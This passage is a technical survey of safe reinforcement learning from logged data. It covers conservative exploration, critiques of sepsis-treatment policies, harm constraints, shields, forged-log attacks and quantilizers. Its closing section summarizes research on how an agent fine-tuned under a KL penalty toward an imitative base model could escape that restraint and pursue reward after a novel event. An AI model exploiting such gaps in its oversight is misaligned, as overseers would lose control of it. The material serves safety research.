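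Their measure of success counts only the best policy found, so a bad policy tried along the way only uses up an attempt. In one of their examples, a safe setting produces a policy worth 1 with 99% probability. A risky setting produces a policy worth 3 or 2 with 10% probability each, and otherwise a worthless one. With three attempts, the best plan starts with the risky setting, although the first policy will be worthless 80% of the time. In a clinic, patients would receive the treatments chosen by that policy.

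### Exploring within a budget

Fine-tuning is a form of exploration, and an offline guarantee doesn't cover it. SPIBB's theorem, for example, applies to the policy the algorithm returns, but not once an update changes that policy. *Conservative exploration* replaces this guarantee with a limit on total losses during learning.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study bandit problems, in which every round is a separate decision. Their example is a company that wants to test new website content but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Write μ₀ for the expected reward of the company's default action and μ_{I_s} for that of the action chosen in round s. The total must then satisfy

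$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad \text{for every round } t$$

where α is the fraction that the company is willing to lose. The left side minus the right side is the *budget*. Each use of the default adds αμ₀ to it, and each use of an action with expected reward μ changes it by μ − (1−α)μ₀.

For the clinic, with μ₀ = 0.612 and α = 0.1, each patient on the baseline adds 0.061 to the budget. If the clinic assumes that a new treatment might never work, each patient on it uses up 0.551. It therefore has to treat nine patients with the baseline before it can try the new treatment on the tenth. The number of patients who could receive the new treatment among the first 100 depends on the lowest success rate that the clinic thinks possible:

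| Lowest plausible success rate | Change in budget per patient | Most patients out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.551 | 10 |
| 0.3 | −0.251 | 19 |
| 0.5 | −0.051 | 54 |
| 0.551 or more | 0 or more | 100 |

With α = 0.01, only one patient in 100 could receive a treatment that might never work, and with α = 0, none could.

Wu and colleagues' Conservative UCB builds on UCB, an optimistic rule that picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound. Before trying that action, the algorithm calculates a lower bound on what the budget would be afterwards. If this bound is negative, the algorithm uses the default instead. As good results come in, the lower bound on the action's value rises, so trying the action uses less of the budget.

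Over n rounds with K alternatives, ordinary UCB's expected loss compared with always choosing the best action is at most on the order of √(nKL), where L grows logarithmically with n. The budget rule adds a term on the order of KL/(αμ₀), which matters less as n grows. A simpler method builds up enough budget to cover all later exploration before it starts exploring. This multiplies the main loss by roughly 1/(αμ₀), or about 16 for the clinic. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid a loss on the order of K/(αμ₀), even if the limit applies only to the final total.

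In practice, these algorithms can use the baseline for a very long time before they explore. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports that a version given the true budget lost only slightly more reward than ordinary UCB. The limit itself therefore causes little of the loss, most of which comes from not knowing how good the new actions are. If the clinic knew that a treatment worked half the time, it could give that treatment to 54 patients instead of ten.

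Because patients also differ, *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) compares each choice with what the baseline would have chosen in the same situation. It compares expected rewards, as Wu and colleagues' main version does. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the limit to the rewards the learner actually collects, so bad luck alone can cause a violation. If the clinic's total had to stay above 90% of the baseline's expected recoveries from the first patient on, the baseline itself would violate the limit at the first patient 39% of the time, because that patient wouldn't recover.

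Sequences of decisions are harder to handle. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that no learner can guarantee that its actual rewards keep up with what the baseline would have earned. Building up a budget is also more difficult, because an experimental treatment may leave a patient in a worse state, where the baseline's next choices earn less than usual. The learner therefore has to consider the effect of a whole policy, including what happens after it returns to the baseline.

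### Waiting for proof instead

The clinic could also avoid planned losses by repeating the offline procedure as its records grow. Thomas and colleagues did this in batches with High-Confidence Policy Improvement. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) does it after every decision, with search rankings as the main application. Its algorithm, SEA, trains a new policy on everything recorded so far while the current policy keeps making decisions. SEA deploys the new policy only when the lower bound on that policy's performance reaches the upper bound on the current policy's.

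This test is stricter than comparing the new policy with a known baseline value. If the proportions in the clinic's log stayed the same, "always B" would pass after about 12,000 records, compared with about 9,000 if the clinic knew the baseline's success rate exactly.

The two approaches also collect different amounts of data on C. Of 1,000 patients, SEA would give C to about ten unless a new policy passed the test. Conservative exploration with α = 0.1 could give C to 100, even if it assumed that C might fail for all of them. Data from 100 patients would be enough to show whether C is much better than B, but the clinic would have to accept up to 61 fewer expected recoveries out of 612.

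Jagerman and colleagues report that SEA never performed worse than the baseline in tests on text classification and document retrieval, and that it learned better policies than methods that never deploy what they learn. They also prove that, at any given time, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1−2δ, although the chance of at least one mistake can grow over many updates. The proof also doesn't account for SEA training and testing each policy on the same records, which High-Confidence Policy Improvement avoids by splitting the data.

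## Treatment policies learned from patient records

The clinic in the three-treatment example made one decision per patient and chose at random. Real hospital records contain long sequences of decisions and may omit the physicians' reasons for them. The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from such records concerns sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Physicians treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels and raise blood pressure. Physicians disagree about how much of each to give and when.

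### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy based on 17,083 intensive-care admissions to one teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's data into four-hour steps, described each step by 48 variables, and clustered the steps into 750 states. Each of two drugs could be withheld or given in one of four dose ranges, which made 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise, with no intermediate rewards.

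The researchers used 80% of the admissions to estimate how patients moved between states, then calculated the best policy in that model. They did this 500 times with different clusterings and used the other 20% to choose the policy with the highest 95% lower bound on its value, calculated with weighted importance sampling and a bootstrap. They then tested that policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

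There, the policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the physicians. The policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%, and less fluid on average. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones.

Testing on a second set of hospitals guards against the bias from picking the best of 500 policies, but the size of the estimated gain is harder to accept. Hospital mortality in the second dataset was 16.4%, equivalent to a value of 67 without discounting. If discounting explains why the physicians' estimate was only 56.9, and if it lowers both values in the same proportion, then the learned policy's value of 84.5 implies that almost nobody would have died under it. The proportions may differ, but an estimate so close to the maximum is a reason to check how it was produced.

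### How many patients the estimate depends on

The *effective sample size* expresses a set of uneven importance weights as a number of equally weighted patients:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where w_i is the importance weight of patient i. If all n weights are equal, the result is n. If one patient has all the weight, it is 1.

If a policy recommends a single action in each state, a patient's weight becomes zero as soon as the physicians do anything else. Suppose the physicians agree with the policy 70% of the time. Over 13 steps, they follow it throughout for 0.7¹³, or about 1%, of patients, so only 37 of 3,855 patients have a nonzero weight. If one of the 37 has ten times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size is about 16.

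*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) measured the loss on sepsis patients from the same hospital, using 750 states and 25 actions. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were co-authors. The table gives averages for two policies that each recommend a single action per state.

| Patients in the test set | Number | Average stay, in four-hour steps |
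|---|---|---|
| All | 3,855 | 13 |
| Treated throughout as the physicians' most common choices would recommend | 167 | 6 |
| Treated throughout as the learned policy would recommend | 25 | 3.7 |

These figures count every patient with a nonzero weight, so the effective sample size cannot be larger. With 25 patients and a mortality of 20%, the standard error is 8 percentage points, too large to reliably detect even a halving of mortality. If the same proportion of patients had nonzero weights in the AI Clinician's second dataset, it would supply about 500. That would reduce the sampling error, but those patients would probably still have unusually short stays.

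### Evaluations that favor giving no treatment

Gottesman and colleagues compared several estimators of policy value over 50 random splits of the data. The unweighted ones gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. An estimate from a fitted model of the patients was steadier, at about 70. But with a discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, even a policy under which every patient survived would be worth only about 51.

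Weighted per-decision importance sampling produced plausible estimates but ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the physicians'. That policy's score counts only patients who never received either treatment, and physicians leave patients untreated mostly when they are less ill. A weighted doubly robust estimator ranked the learned policy first, but it uses the fitted model and so shares some of the model's optimistic bias.

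In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out the same anomaly in the AI Clinician's own results. In most of the 500 models, giving no drugs scored higher than the physicians' treatment.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agree that the evaluation of the no-drug policy uses only the healthiest patients, but argue that their own policy does not benefit from this because it recommends more vasopressor than physicians gave. This shows that the policy hasn't simply learned to withhold treatment, but not that the patients who happened to match its recommendations were typical. The estimator also cannot correct for patients whom the log doesn't contain.

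The finding that mortality was lowest where the doses given matched those recommended is weaker evidence still. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their learned policy, a policy that picked doses at random and one that never treated anyone. All three graphs were U-shaped, with the lowest mortality at zero difference, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so for almost any policy that recommends low doses, mortality is high among patients whose actual doses were much larger. Most of the recommended doses were low on the graph's scale because three of the four dose ranges covered only small amounts.

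Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge another flaw in their version of the graph. It averages each patient's differences over time, so someone who received a liter too much and later a liter too little counts as a perfect match.

### What the policy would do for a patient

Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system to examine individual recommendations, using 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. One patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period, and their version of the policy suggested no treatment. They attribute this to the four-hour time steps and the lack of a reward for keeping blood pressure up. If a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same four hours, the record may show a patient with normal pressure who received the drug.

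This case is weak evidence about the original policy, because Jeter and colleagues used hourly steps and a much sicker group, and they showed only one patient. Komorowski and colleagues point out that physicians had also tolerated that patient's low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests an unrecorded reason. They add that randomized trials have found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, and that treatments that improve short-term measurements have sometimes worsened survival. The objection to four-hour steps is still valid, though, and the developers accept that they are coarse.

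They also tested whether their model fits the data by simulating 2.5 million patients under the physicians' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, and actual mortality was 22.5%. A model built from the frequencies in the log should match this closely. The AI policy's value depends on what happens when treatment differs from the physicians', which this test doesn't measure.

A policy can also change greatly for reasons unrelated to medicine. When Gottesman and colleagues clustered the same patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies recommended the same treatment only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. Policies that picked among the 25 actions at random would agree 4% of the time.

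Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) extended this criticism to the whole field in *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination*. They ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset and found that the ranking of algorithms changed with the evaluation measure, the reward and how states were defined. In some setups, a random policy outscored the learned ones. They also object that studies often leave out simple comparisons, such as a policy that imitates physicians. A new method's lead over older ones in a single setup is therefore weak evidence that it would treat patients better.

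### When the record omits the reason for treatment

Even with a large effective sample, an estimate can be wrong if something unrecorded influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Statisticians call this *hidden confounding*. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients and a drug that helps everyone:

| Patients | Received the drug | Died | Did not receive it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
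| Mildly ill | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |

In each row, mortality was lower with the drug. Overall, though, 33% of the patients who received it died, compared with 18% of those who didn't, because physicians gave it mostly to the severely ill. A learner can compare patients within each row if the records include severity. Without that information, it has only the totals and stops using the drug. It estimates that mortality will fall from the current 25.5% to 18%, but mortality rises to 30%.

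Pessimism doesn't prevent this mistake, because each choice has 1,000 records. Any penalty based on counts is the same for both, and SPIBB with a threshold of 50 would let the learner change either. The harmful policy would even pass a safety test at 95% confidence, because the empirical Bernstein lower bound on its survival rate is 75.2%, above the current 74.5%. More records of the same kind would only make the result look more certain.

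Gottesman and colleagues saw something similar in their sepsis policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Two errors probably contributed. Physicians almost never leave such patients untreated, so the estimated value of doing so was an extrapolation. Aggressive treatment also looked bad because the patients who received it were likely to die anyway. Pessimism can correct the first error but not the second.

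No statistical test can establish that the records contain every confounder. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to ask clinicians what information guides their decisions and check that the data include it. The learner must also keep that information. If a clustering algorithm puts mildly and severely ill patients into one state, the policy cannot depend on severity, even though the hospital recorded it.

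### Staying close to current practice

The AI Clinician's developers had built in one protection, excluding actions that physicians rarely took. Komorowski and colleagues report that physicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. A 5% threshold is low, because the training data contain roughly 260 records per state, and 5% of those is about 13.

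Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, used BCQ to train a policy for ventilator settings on 21,595 patients from one database. They tested it on 5,105 patients from another and estimated lower mortality than the physicians achieved. But two thirds of the patients in the first database had missing data, and for half of those, at least 87% of the values were filled in. When no earlier measurement existed, the researchers used the next one, which a physician would not yet have had.

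Testing a policy on data from other hospitals, as both studies did, can show that it reflects one hospital's habits or did well by chance, but it can't remove confounding that the hospitals share. If physicians everywhere give more of a drug to sicker patients and the records omit the same signs of illness, the drug will look harmful in every dataset.

A more cautious design lets the policy leave decisions to physicians. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) developed a policy for prescribing loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid from the body. Each day, the policy recommends a diuretic, recommends against one or makes no recommendation. They trained it on 29,765 hospitalizations from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019. For training, they combined BCQ with a penalty on uncertain states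 and actions, and chose the settings by averaging results over ten splits of the data.

The final policy has 60 states. In 36 of them, the estimated outcomes of the two choices are so similar that the policy leaves the choice to the physician. In 22, it recommends what most physicians already do, and in two it recommends the opposite. Where the policy differs from what most physicians do, its estimated mortality is 2.2%, compared with 3.8% under the physicians. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

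This result is more believable than the AI Clinician's near-elimination of deaths, and physicians can examine two recommendations more easily than 750. But the confidence interval accounts only for the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients. If physicians withheld diuretics in those states because of something missing from the record, the true difference could be zero or reversed.

### Finding treatments to avoid

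Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-Risk States and Treatments*, set a more modest goal. Instead of looking for the best treatment, their method looks for treatments likely to lead to a *dead end*, a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does. It learns a value Q_D with a reward of −1 for death, zero for everything else and no discounting. A policy must then satisfy

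$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment leads to death 80% of the time even with the best care afterwards, Q_D is −0.8 and the policy may choose that treatment at most 20% of the time. Under this rule, physicians choose among the remaining treatments.

In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) also start from bad decisions, arguing that people can identify a clearly poor treatment more reliably than the best one. They select treatments that had immediate adverse effects when better options were evident, and use them to learn a reward that ranks policies by quality. On 19,711 sepsis records, they estimate 19.6% lower mortality than with the best competing method.

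Avoiding harm is easier to learn from data than finding the best treatment, since a warning can be useful without a complete treatment plan. Confounding can still bias the results. If severity is left out of the two-row example, Q_D would be −0.33 for the drug and −0.18 for withholding it, so the method would restrict the drug more tightly even though it helps.

### Recent estimates from old records

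The most prominent recent sepsis study concerns when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule from 3,608 patients and tested it on 10,217 others. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, while physicians started it in 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower when treatment was similar to what the rule recommended.

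The rule is narrow enough to test in a trial, and it held up across several datasets. But its recommendations differ from physicians' decisions for more than half of the patients, and the adjustment can't account for reasons missing from the records.

The evidence is weaker for a policy on glucocorticoids, which suppress inflammation. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used conservative Q-learning to train a policy on data from 3,070 patients and tested it on 372 from other hospitals. Fitted Q evaluation estimated the policy's value at 1.94 and the physicians' at 1.84 in the first database, and at 1.82 and 1.71 in the second. The confidence intervals did not overlap.

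These values don't fit the stated rewards. Survival earns 1 and death −1, so with the first database's mortality of 38.6%, the physicians' average is about 0.23. An alternative reward adds at most 0.15 per day for improvements in organ function and blood sugar, which over seven days could raise the average to 1.28 at most. The reported 1.84 is therefore either on a different scale or much too high. A difference of 0.1 between two such estimates is hard to interpret.

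The choice of patients causes further problems. Zhang and colleagues excluded everyone who never received a glucocorticoid. They also excluded patients with fewer than three days of observations, which removes the fastest deaths and recoveries. The learned policy gives glucocorticoids less often than physicians do. That may be good advice, but confounding would produce the same result if physicians give the drugs to their sickest patients.

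Policies for mechanical circulatory support, in which a device pumps blood for a failing heart, are at an earlier stage. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) reviews three computational studies. The most developed one used data from 379 patients to learn a policy for reducing the pump's support. The researchers fitted a model of the circulation to some patients and checked its forecasts on others, but they estimated the policy's value inside the same model.

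Li and colleagues object that accurate forecasts can't certify the policy. The forecasts were accurate for the support levels that physicians chose, but the policy can only improve on physicians by choosing different levels, for which the model has little evidence. The reward also combines blood-flow measurements and penalties rather than measuring survival. Because every patient in the data had a pump, the studies can't show who should receive one. The review recommends that policies abstain where similar patients never received the proposed action, and that researchers report the effective sample size with every value estimate.

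### Results in treated patients

All the results above are estimates of what would have happened to past patients. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for clinical use and needed prospective testing. Li and colleagues found no learned policy for circulatory support that anyone had run on current patients, even in silent mode, where the system records its recommendations but hides them from physicians. They regard silent running as the first step after retrospective evaluation, then studies of how physicians use the system, then randomized trials.

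Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an insulin-dosing policy on hospital records, using a learned model of how patients respond. They compared its recommendations with physicians' and then used it to treat 16 hospital patients. The patients' average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar.

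The trial shows that physicians can use such a policy under supervision without obvious short-term harm. It had no control group, and blood glucose often improves in hospital anyway, so it can't show that the policy did better than physicians would have. Sixteen patients are also too few to detect rare harms reliably. If a dangerous error affected one patient in 20, a trial of this size would miss it 44% of the time.

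Insulin dosing is an easier case than sepsis treatment because blood glucose responds within hours and staff measure it several times a day, whereas the AI Clinician's only reward was survival at 90 days. Trials that measure deaths also have to be much larger. A randomized trial would need about 1,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming the diuretic study's estimated fall in mortality from 3.8% to 2.2%, and all of them would have to be in situations where the policy disagrees with usual practice.

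## What a no-worse-than-baseline guarantee leaves out

Even without confounding, a treatment policy can meet the safe policy improvement condition and still be dangerous, because the condition only limits how far the average outcome may fall below the old policy's. A harm may be missing from the reward or not show up in the average. The old policy may itself be harmful, and conditions may have changed since the hospital collected its records.

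### Averages can hide disasters

In this hypothetical example, a success is worth 1, a disaster −1 and any other outcome 0.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | 62% |
| Disaster | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average reward | 0.599 | 0.610 |

The new policy meets the guarantee even with ζ at zero. For every 10,000 patients, it produces 200 more successes and 90 more disasters than the baseline. If a disaster is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a success is good, the new policy is worse.

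A heavier penalty for disasters would make the new policy fail the test, but it would make good changes fail too. If a disaster scores −100, the baseline averages 0.50 and the new policy −0.38. The penalty also widens the range of possible outcomes, and confidence bounds depend on that range. Even with 1,000 records of the new policy itself, the range term in Maurer and Pontil's bound would subtract 0.87 from the estimated average. The success rate can't rise by more than 0.40, which is too little to offset that.

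Rare disasters may also be missing from the log. If none of 1,000 patients suffers one, the clinic can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, three times the old policy's rate. In the three-treatment example, if none of the 90 patients on B or the ten on C suffered one, the clinic could rule out, with the same confidence, only rates above 3.3% for B and 26% for C.

### A separate limit for each harm

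Instead of folding every harm into one reward, a user can limit each harm separately. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call algorithms that enforce such limits *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. For every harm i, the algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g_i(\hat\pi) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i$$

where π̂ is the policy it returns and g_i measures the harm, with values above zero unacceptable. In their reinforcement learning version, g is the expected harm under the new policy minus that under the old one. The user only has to recognize the harm in a record, for example by scoring a day with dangerously low blood sugar as 1 and any other day as 0. The algorithm's designer supplies the statistical test. In the table above, g for disasters is 0.9 percentage points, so the algorithm may return that policy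 with probability at most δ, however many successes it adds.

Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, where the policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. Guarding against a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would take far more data, and until the algorithm had that data, it would usually keep the old policy. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't prevent harms the user never considered.

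*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends Soft-SPIBB to several rewards, which the user supplies along with a weight for each. The algorithm maximizes the weighted total within Soft-SPIBB's budget for change. It also applies the condition from Scholl and colleagues' repaired algorithm to each reward separately, so the new policy can't look worse than the baseline on any reward in any state. A similar bound on the loss then holds for each reward, and adding rewards loosens it very little. The condition can still block changes most people would accept, such as a treatment that saves many lives but causes slightly more nausea.

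On 100 randomly generated grids with a goal and pits, a learner that added up the weighted rewards often did worse than the baseline on one of the rewards, even with large logs. With a suitably chosen budget, the multi-objective version kept the rate of such failures below the permitted 10%.

Satija and colleagues also used records from 20,954 sepsis patients, with the AI Clinician's states and doses. They added a second reward that penalized any treatment appearing fewer than ten times in the log for the patient's state. In 722 of the 750 states, physicians' most common choice was to give no vasopressor. A policy trained only on survival recommended a vasopressor in 562 of those 722 states, while a policy that weighted both rewards equally did so in 93. These counts come directly from the policies, so they don't depend on estimates of what would have happened to patients.

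The survival estimates are less convincing. On a scale where 100 means that everyone survived, the physicians scored 64.8 and the survival-only policy scored 97.7. That would mean almost no deaths, an improbable result similar to the one estimated for the AI Clinician. With all the weight on survival, the constrained policy scored 66.1, barely above the physicians. With equal weights it scored 86.8, but a learner without Soft-SPIBB's budget scored the same, and one with no constraints scored 87.2. That gain came from the choice of weights rather than the guarantee. Satija and colleagues warn that the results don't mean the policies are ready for intensive care.

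### When the old policy is unsafe

Comparisons with the old policy permit whatever harm it already does. SPIBB can even preserve that harm, because it copies the baseline wherever data are thin. A fixed limit avoids this problem. Chemingui and colleagues maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit κ. Their method trains an ordinary offline learner on the adjusted reward

$$r' = r - \lambda\big(c - (1-\gamma)\kappa\big)$$

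where c is the cost of a step and λ the price of harm. Previous methods adjusted λ using off-policy evaluation, whose errors could build up from one round to the next. Chemingui and colleagues instead fix a few possible prices, usually five, and let a bandit algorithm switch among them as training proceeds.

In simulated driving, flying and walking with a tight limit, their method was the only one of nine whose average cost stayed within the limit on all eight tasks. Here too, an average can hide a run that exceeds the limit. On one drone task, the mean cost was 0.68 of the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18 across three training runs. Since costs can't be negative, two runs must have had almost no cost and the third about twice the limit. The convergence theorem applies to a mixture of policies from all rounds of training, but the practical version returns only the last policy.

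Galesloot and colleagues deal with a dangerous baseline by removing its riskiest actions. Their *shield* needs a list of unsafe states and target states, and knowledge of which transitions are possible. It works as follows:

1. Give every transition probability an interval around its observed frequency, wide enough that all the intervals hold at once with probability at least 1−δ.
2. For each action, calculate the best achievable chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the least favorable probabilities within the intervals.
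3. Block the action unless the corresponding risk is below a threshold θ.
4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline, divide their probability equally among the allowed ones, and run SPIBB from this corrected baseline.

In 1,000 runs on each of four tasks, shielding generally improved both average performance and the mean of the worst 1% of runs when logs were small. On a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the worst-1% mean with the shield was higher than the average without it at every log size. On a frozen-lake task, however, policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

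The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. In a problem with 50 states, four actions and four possible next states for each action, 100 records of an action leave an uncertainty of ±0.22 in each transition probability. The threshold in three of the tasks was 0.2, so with little data every action may fail it. The algorithm then allows the least risky actions, and the theorem no longer applies.

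The shield also does not account for risks already taken. Suppose an action earns a reward but leads to disaster 19% of the time, and otherwise returns the learner to the same state, where a safe route to the target is still available. With accurate estimates and θ = 0.2, the shield allows this action every time. A policy that takes it ten times in a row has an 88% chance of disaster.

### Changes, repeated updates and forged records

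These guarantees also assume that the environment stays as it was when the log was made. In the three-treatment example, B succeeded for 63 of 90 patients, but it could have succeeded for 36 of the first 45 and only 27 of the last 45. Its recent success rate would then be 60%, below the baseline's 61.2%, and would fall to 40% for the next 45 patients if the decline continued at the same pace. A test that ignores the order of the records can't detect such a decline.

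Galesloot and colleagues cite 2020 work by Chandak and colleagues on safe policy improvement in changing environments. One general approach is to estimate a policy's performance in each past period, fit a trend and test the forecast instead of the average. Forecasting needs more data than averaging. With only these two periods, the forecast for B has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for the overall average. Forecasting also fails if the change is sudden, as when a resistant infection reaches the hospital.

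Repeated updates add risk. Twenty independent updates, each with a 5% chance of producing a worse policy, have a 64% chance of at least one failure, the same as twenty candidates tested at once. The remedy is again to divide the 5% among them. Actual failures may be much rarer than the limit. In the mountain-car tests of High-Confidence Policy Improvement, the error rate stayed below 0.6%. At a rate of 0.6%, 20 independent updates would have about an 11% chance of at least one failure. The small losses permitted at each update can also add up, as with Deep SPI. At ζ = 0.01, 20 updates may lose a total of 0.2. Comparing each new policy with the original prevents this but doesn't protect improvements made along the way.

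Someone could also tamper with the log, a threat to safe reinforcement learning that Ozisik and Thomas studied in 2020. For example, adding 27 forged recoveries on B would raise the empirical Bernstein bound for "always B" from 0.37 to 0.614, enough to pass the test against a baseline of 0.612 whatever B's true success rate. Forgeries on rare treatments are particularly effective because importance weights multiply their influence. The clinic might notice that B makes up 11.4% of the records instead of the expected 9%, but altering outcomes instead of adding patients would leave that share unchanged.

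### Staying close to a trusted policy

Listing every harm becomes harder as a system becomes more capable, because it may find strategies its designers never imagined. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a program whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. The program might cause a crash because its goal gives crashes no weight. The announcement introduces Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers*, which limit optimization without requiring a definition of harm.

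A quantilizer ranks the actions that a trusted policy π₀ might take by their estimated reward. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the trusted policy's own probabilities. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any cost c that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

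In the clinic, treatments B and C make up the top 10% of the old policy's choices. With q = 0.1, B therefore rises from 9% to 90% of patients and C from 1% to 10%. The estimated success rate is 0.72, and any harm the reward ignores is at most ten times as common as before.

A factor of ten is acceptable only if the trusted policy almost never causes serious harm. It would allow the disaster rate in the earlier table to rise from 0.1% to 1%. The rule must also apply to whole plans, because if a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chose each of ten successive actions separately, the bound on the whole sequence would be a factor of ten billion.

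*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. It caps the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any action, and estimates the harm at each cap by reweighting the safe policy's records. It starts with a cap that leaves the safe policy almost unchanged, and considers larger caps as long as the estimated harm, plus an allowance for error, stays within the user's limit. This guards against the bias from picking the best-looking of many candidates.

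The method keeps expected harm within the limit, on average over possible logs, provided the environment doesn't change. Unlike the quantilizer's bound, it applies only to harms the user can measure. In tests on designing biological molecules, moderate limits improved the results because fewer trials went to designs that couldn't work.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns alongside a trusted mentor and judges each plan by its worst outcome among the models of the world it still finds plausible. Past experience can't rule out a model in which an unprecedented event leads to disaster, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing such events. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent at least matches the mentor's performance and, with a probability the designer can set as high as desired, avoids causing any unprecedented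 event up to a chosen level of complexity. The designer doesn't have to define which events are bad. But the agent would also avoid beneficial actions without precedent, and the paper offers no practical algorithm for a powerful agent.

### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

Developers who fine-tune language models commonly penalize departures from a base model that imitates human writing. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities:

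$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right]$$

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 diverges from the base policy by at most ln 10, or about 2.3. A limit of 10 is much more permissive, because it lets the new policy always do something that the base policy does only once in about 22,000 episodes.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even a fairly strict limit on divergence from the base policy can fail when that policy is an imitation. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because its training data don't rule the action out. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people being imitated. SPIBB has a milder version of this problem when it has to estimate the baseline from the log.

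Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behavior and gives more weight to shorter ones. Any explanation has a twin that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts that people will pursue the agent's reward above everything else. Both fit the past records equally well, so if describing the twin takes 20 more bits, the imitator must give it at least about a millionth of the original's weight. After the new event, an agent can therefore switch permanently to pursuing reward for a one-time KL penalty of about 14 nats. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

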